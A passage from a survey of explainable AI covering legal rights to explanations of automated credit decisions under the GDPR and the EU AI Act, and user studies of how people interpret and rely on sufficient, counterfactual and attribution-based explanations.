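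In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR right to information about automated decisions is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Its main purpose is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used.

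The Court added that the Austrian court could find it enough to tell the woman how far different data would have led to a different result. That is a necessary explanation that includes the size of the change. However, the Court allows this form of explanation without requiring it, and it doesn't require a sufficient set either. A single counterfactual may also not be enough, because it includes only the data that would have to change, and the company may have used much more.

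Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. They can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the organisation using the system must provide the explanation, even when a human takes part in the decision. The phrase "main elements" does not require sufficient or necessary reasons, so a list of high-scoring features might satisfy it if the scores reflect what the system did.

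It is unclear whether borrowers can rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to that date. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies credit-scoring systems as high-risk was postponed, so a lender could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until 2 December 2027, and the amended text doesn't settle the point.

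### What counterfactual advice leaves out

Someone who wants to contest a decision may need reasons that a counterfactual omits. Suppose the applicant who asked for €25,000 has a poor payment history only because the lender's records include another person's missed payments. The correct record would earn 40 points, and the lender would have approved €22,500. If the letter mentions only that the lender would have approved €7,500, the applicant may accept the smaller loan and never discover the mistake.

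That letter would also be inadequate under Regulation B. The commentary forbids lenders from leaving out a principal reason, and payment history has the largest shortfall under both accepted methods.

Discrimination is even easier to miss, because advice on recourse normally leaves out characteristics that people can't change. In the German credit example, this would remove "female" from the list of changes, but a man whose sex contributed to his refusal would need that item more than any other to challenge the decision. A search meant to help people contest decisions should therefore let protected characteristics vary, even when the advice on what to do next leaves them out.

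A lender can choose which correct counterfactual to report, just as it can choose among sufficient sets. It might tell an applicant that a smaller loan would have been approved, but not that the same application from a different postcode would have been approved too.

An applicant who is given reasons without counterfactuals doesn't learn what change would be enough for approval. If the letter lists only payment history and income, the applicant may spend a year improving one and still be refused. A more useful letter would give the points for all three features, the records behind them and the largest loan the lender would have approved. The applicant could then correct the payment record before deciding whether to borrow less.

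Lenders may object that publishing the points would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that under the GDPR, a company that makes this objection must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

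## How users interpret and rely on explanations

Even an accurate and complete letter can leave an applicant with false beliefs about the lender's model. A loan officer who sees an explanation beside the model's advice faces a similar risk when deciding whether to follow that advice. Researchers have to test explanations on users, because running the model can't show how people will interpret them.

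### Trust and reliance

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) adopts a definition under which people trust a machine if they believe it will do a certain job in a certain context and accept the risk that it won't. The trust is *warranted* if the machine can do the job and people trust it for that reason. A loan officer who trusts an accurate model only because its charts look professional has unwarranted trust, because they would also trust a bad model with the same charts.

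Reliance is how people act on a model's advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2023) defines *appropriate reliance* as accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is *overreliance*, and rejecting correct advice is *underreliance*. If a model gives two loan officers the right advice on 80 of 100 applications, an officer who accepts all of it overrelies on the model in 20 cases, while one who rejects all of it underrelies in 80.

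| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Officer who is more selective | 70 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 85 |

If an explanation persuaded the selective officer to accept everything, agreement with the model would rise from 75 to 100 per cent, but the officer would make five more mistakes.

Most studies ask participants to rate their trust and treat a higher rating as a success. Miller objects that a good explanation of a poor model should lower trust. People's ratings also often don't match their behavior. Miller recommends experiments in which participants get to know two systems, one deliberately made worse, and then choose one to do a task for them without seeing its answer. The participants must also have something to lose. The better the explanation, the more often they should choose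 the better system.

### Two conclusions from one highlighted word

A user who sees a highlighted feature may conclude that the model will produce the same output whenever the feature is present, or that the output would have been different without it. Most explanations justify only one of these conclusions, if either.

| Explanation | "Same decision whenever these are present" | "Different decision without these" |
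|---|---|---|
| Strictly sufficient set | Yes, within the range tested | No |
| Anchor with 95% precision | Usually, for inputs like those sampled | No |
| Counterfactual example | No | Yes, for the change shown |
| LIME or SHAP score | No | No |

In an example from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), a model rated a film review positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". Participants had to predict the model's rating after "bittersweet" was changed to "teary" and two other words were changed. The rating became negative, but only 7 of 13 answers were correct, and no type of explanation had made participants more accurate than they had been without one. The anchor covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave no information about the altered review. LIME was misleading because it gave all three changed words weights below 0.04, which suggested that changing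 them would make little difference.

Some text classifiers work in two stages, in which a selector picks words from the text and a predictor assigns the class from those words alone. Researchers usually call the selected words, or highlight, a faithful explanation because the predictor sees no other words. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that readers assume more, treating the highlight as they would a person's reasons, for example as a summary of the evidence that led to the decision. The two-stage design doesn't guarantee that the highlight can be read this way.

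In one example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it's so short. The selector could decide that the review is negative because of the word "Iran", then highlight "disappointed" because that word will lead the predictor to the same answer. The highlight looks sensible but hides the real reason, so someone disputing the decision would challenge the wrong word.

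Highlights can also reveal the class through their position, as in the label encoding that Puli and colleagues define. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one two-stage method, the classifier was right for 69 per cent of film reviews, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They note that this shows only that the design doesn't prevent the predictor from using the positions, not that the predictor does use them.

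Even if the selector isn't misleading, its highlight doesn't justify either conclusion. The selector might highlight something else in the next review that contains "disappointed", or another negative word in this review if "disappointed" were deleted. Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model first decides from the whole text and the selector then selects words that support the decision. Readers can then correctly treat the highlight as evidence for the decision, but they still can't assume that the model needed it.

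### Explanations that look right

Experts may judge an explanation by whether it agrees with what they know. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students images with a highlighted region. Each image came with a score for how faithfully the explanation matched the model's behaviour. Participants then had to recommend or reject the model.

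When doctors judged chest X-rays, their answers depended on whether the highlighted region made medical sense, not on the faithfulness score. Students without medical knowledge tended to follow the score. But when the students learned to tell male from female monarch butterflies, they behaved like the doctors on that task.

It is reasonable to reject a model if a faithful explanation shows that it relies on the wrong part of an X-ray. Recommending a model because an *unfaithful* explanation marks the right part is a mistake, since that trust is unwarranted. The experiment was small, and its models and explanations were invented, with scores close to 0 or 1. Real explanations seldom come with a score, so laypeople would have less information than these students did.

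### Predicting the model from rules and scores

If people understand a model, they should be able to predict what it will do. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested this when they introduced anchors, which are rules, and reported that people predicted a model's behaviour more precisely and with less effort from anchors than from LIME explanations. Hase and Bansal point out that participants didn't have to predict every case, which favours narrow rules because people can skip the cases that a rule doesn't cover. They also point out that the study didn't balance cases the model got right and wrong, so people could do well by guessing the true answer.

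Hase and Bansal ran 39 tests with trained undergraduates that corrected both problems. Participants predicted the model's output for either new inputs or altered versions of the explained ones, before and after seeing explanations. The *decision boundary* explanation showed a path of small edits leading to a counterfactual example. A combined version added LIME, an anchor and a similar known case. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent margins of error.

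| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on the income data clearly helped participants. The comparison between anchors and decision boundaries is especially relevant here because anchors give approximately sufficient conditions for a prediction, while decision boundaries show a change that reverses it. Participants saw the same inputs with either method. Anchors did slightly better on both new and altered inputs, but all of these differences were well within the margins of error. The results therefore don't support the expectation that anchors would help more with new inputs and decision boundaries more with altered ones.

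Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Higher ratings did not reliably go with more correct answers, so asking users which explanation they find clearest is a poor substitute for testing them.

*Beyond Attribution* (2024) reports clearer gains for an image classifier. Compared with attribution scores, sufficient conditions raised the precision of users' predictions by 8.1 percentage points, and counterfactuals raised it by 14.2. The two groups had different tasks, so the larger gain doesn't show that counterfactuals work better. The counterfactual group predicted whether the model would give a new image a different label, which is what counterfactuals explain.

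### "Because" and "if"

Psychologists have compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which may sound like comparing necessary explanations with sufficient ones. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, gave 127 people an app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive legally. One counterfactual explanation was that John, who had drunk 4 units, would have been under the limit with only 3. The matching causal explanation was that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group saw only the decision. All participants, including the control group, predicted the app's decisions in 40 cases with feedback and 40 without.

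| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but not significantly more accurate than the causal group. Yet it reported much more trust and satisfaction than the causal group. Ratings alone would have made counterfactuals look far more useful than they were. No group scored much above 50 per cent, which participants could have achieved by always giving the same answer, because half of the people in the cases were over the limit.

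This experiment doesn't compare necessary with sufficient explanations. Warren and colleagues chose each feature because changing it alone reversed the decision, then used that same feature in both explanations, so the number of units was necessary in both. "Because he drank 4 units" isn't sufficient, since a heavier person might have drunk 4 units and stayed under the limit. The main difference between the explanations is that the counterfactual also gives a value that would have changed the outcome.

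*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) used the same app and a less familiar one that judged whether chemicals were safe. In the first experiment, 177 people rated explanations in 16 cases and then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new ones. Participants found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but predicted no more accurately with them. In a second experiment, participants made their own decisions instead of predicting the app's, and counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy more than causal ones did.

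*Explanations and Familiarity in XAI* (Celar, 2023) covers four such experiments with 731 people in total. Counterfactuals had an advantage for people's own decisions only when the app was correct. This limits how far counterfactuals can promote appropriate reliance, which also requires people to decide well when the app is wrong.

Preferences can also depend on what people want to do. In a 17-person study in *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025), users of a smart environment preferred causal explanations when short of time, because the wording was simpler. They preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem.

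### Checking the advice

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit of a correct answer. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people may accept the advice without checking it.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI:

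- In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. In harder ones, they reduced it.
- Two studies varied how hard the explanations were to use, and easier explanations reduced overreliance more.
- Overreliance also fell when correct answers earned more money.
- The last study measured how much explanations were worth to people. They valued explanations more in harder mazes, and valued easy explanations more than difficult ones.

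People can check an explanation of a route through a maze against the maze itself, but a loan officer who reads that income and savings were sufficient for an approval can't verify this from the application form. Even if the explanation is true, the model may have been wrong to approve the loan. Sufficient and necessary explanations describe the model, so they help someone detect bad advice only if that person also knows which features should affect the decision.

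Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested how people rely on a model's loan advice. They divided 288 people into six groups, and each person judged the same eight applications. One group had no advice, and another had advice without an explanation. The other four groups had advice with one type of explanation each, either SHAP scores, an Anchors rule, three DiCE counterfactuals or three similar cases. The model was right about five of the eight applications.

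When the model stated high confidence, the odds that people agreed with it more than tripled, although its confident advice was right in only two of four cases and its less confident advice in three of four. The effects of explanations were uncertain. Counterfactuals and SHAP scores appeared to improve accuracy, but neither result met the study's threshold for significance.

A follow-up analysis separated right from wrong advice. The estimated effect of counterfactuals on accuracy was 0.87 in log-odds, with a correction of −0.84 for cases where the model was right. If the variables were coded in the usual way, counterfactuals helped people when the advice was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. That would mean they reduced overreliance, in contrast to Celar's results. Cau and Spano had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. Participants also found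 counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP scores.

The best explanation may also depend on the person. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed data from 242 people in the loan study and a similar one on job applications. It compared feature scores with rules and general summaries of the model when the model gave wrong advice with low confidence. Among people who don't much enjoy demanding thinking, about 28 per cent copied the advice when shown a rule or summary, and 11 per cent did when shown feature scores. Among people who do enjoy it, 17 per cent copied the advice with a rule or summary and about 24 per cent with feature scores. This result is based on only 133 decisions.

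### The experiment nobody seems to have done

The loan study and the tests by Hase and Bansal come closest to comparing sufficient with necessary explanations. Both used anchors and counterfactuals for the same predictions, but neither reports a direct test of one against the other. The formats also differed. In the loan study, for instance, people saw either one rule or three counterfactuals, so any difference in results could come from the number of examples. Its participants judged whether the loan should be approved, which doesn't show what they believed about the model.

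No experiment appears to isolate the difference between how users interpret sufficient and necessary explanations, although Camburu and colleagues and Bharti, Yi and Sulam have called for user studies of this kind. Such a study could use the two lenders from the SHAP example, one requiring both an income and savings and the other accepting either. Participants would read why an applicant with both got the loan, then say whether someone with an income but no savings would get it too.

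| Lender | Explanation of the approval | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Requires both | "Income and savings together are enough" | Can't tell |
| Requires both | "Without savings, we would have refused" | No |
| Accepts either | "An income is enough" | Yes |
| Accepts either | "With neither, we would have refused" | Can't tell |

Someone who answers "no" after reading that income and savings together are enough has mistaken a sufficient explanation for a necessary one. The experiment must therefore count "can't tell" as correct when the explanation doesn't determine the answer. Hase and Bansal required a prediction every time, which stopped people from skipping difficult cases but forced anyone who realised the "bittersweet" rule no longer applied to guess.

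### One explanation or several

Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods must distinguish sufficient from necessary factors. The obvious way is to report both, since a single explanation can mislead. The sufficient mask for a brain scan, for example, left out some of the haemorrhages. But more information doesn't always help users. In Hase and Bansal's tests, users rated the combined explanations among the highest, but these explanations brought no clear gain in accuracy.

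A study of predictive policing found a similar gap between trust and performance. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations as text, pictures and a combination of the two on 12 retired police officers and 180 laypeople. The combination raised the officers' reported trust but didn't improve their decisions, and no format produced appropriate trust. With only 12 officers in four groups, the result for experts is tentative. The text and pictures also contained the same information, so the study didn't test whether giving users more reasons would help.

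Some evidence favors shorter explanations. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied software agents that explain their actions in terms of beliefs and goals. In one example, an agent whose goal is to get coffee has six reasons for fetching its own staff card, but only two for fetching its own card *instead of a colleague's*. People showed some preference for the narrower explanations and reported more trust in the system. In some situations, giving a full explanation was worse than giving none.

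Amgoud and Cooper favour their necessary reasons because these are compact and usually few. They base this on what people are known to prefer and did not test it with users. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) had laypeople rate six styles of explanation in situations such as a loan refusal or a medical diagnosis. Explanations that contrasted the decision with an alternative were not the most preferred or the easiest to understand overall. Ratings depended on the person and the situation, so a short contrast is not a safe default.

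The other objection is that an institution with several explanations to choose from can pick the most flattering one. For example, the lender that refuses all minority applicants and everyone in the northern district could truthfully report that changing ethnicity alone rarely reverses a refusal, without mentioning that ethnicity alone is enough to cause a refusal.

This is a reason to require both measures. Showing people less at once can reduce overload without letting the institution choose which results to report. A lender could give applicants a short explanation that answers their question and make the remaining results available on request, as long as a rule fixed in advance determines what goes in the short version. The studies above don't test this arrangement, or whether users notice when an institution has chosen the explanation that suits it.
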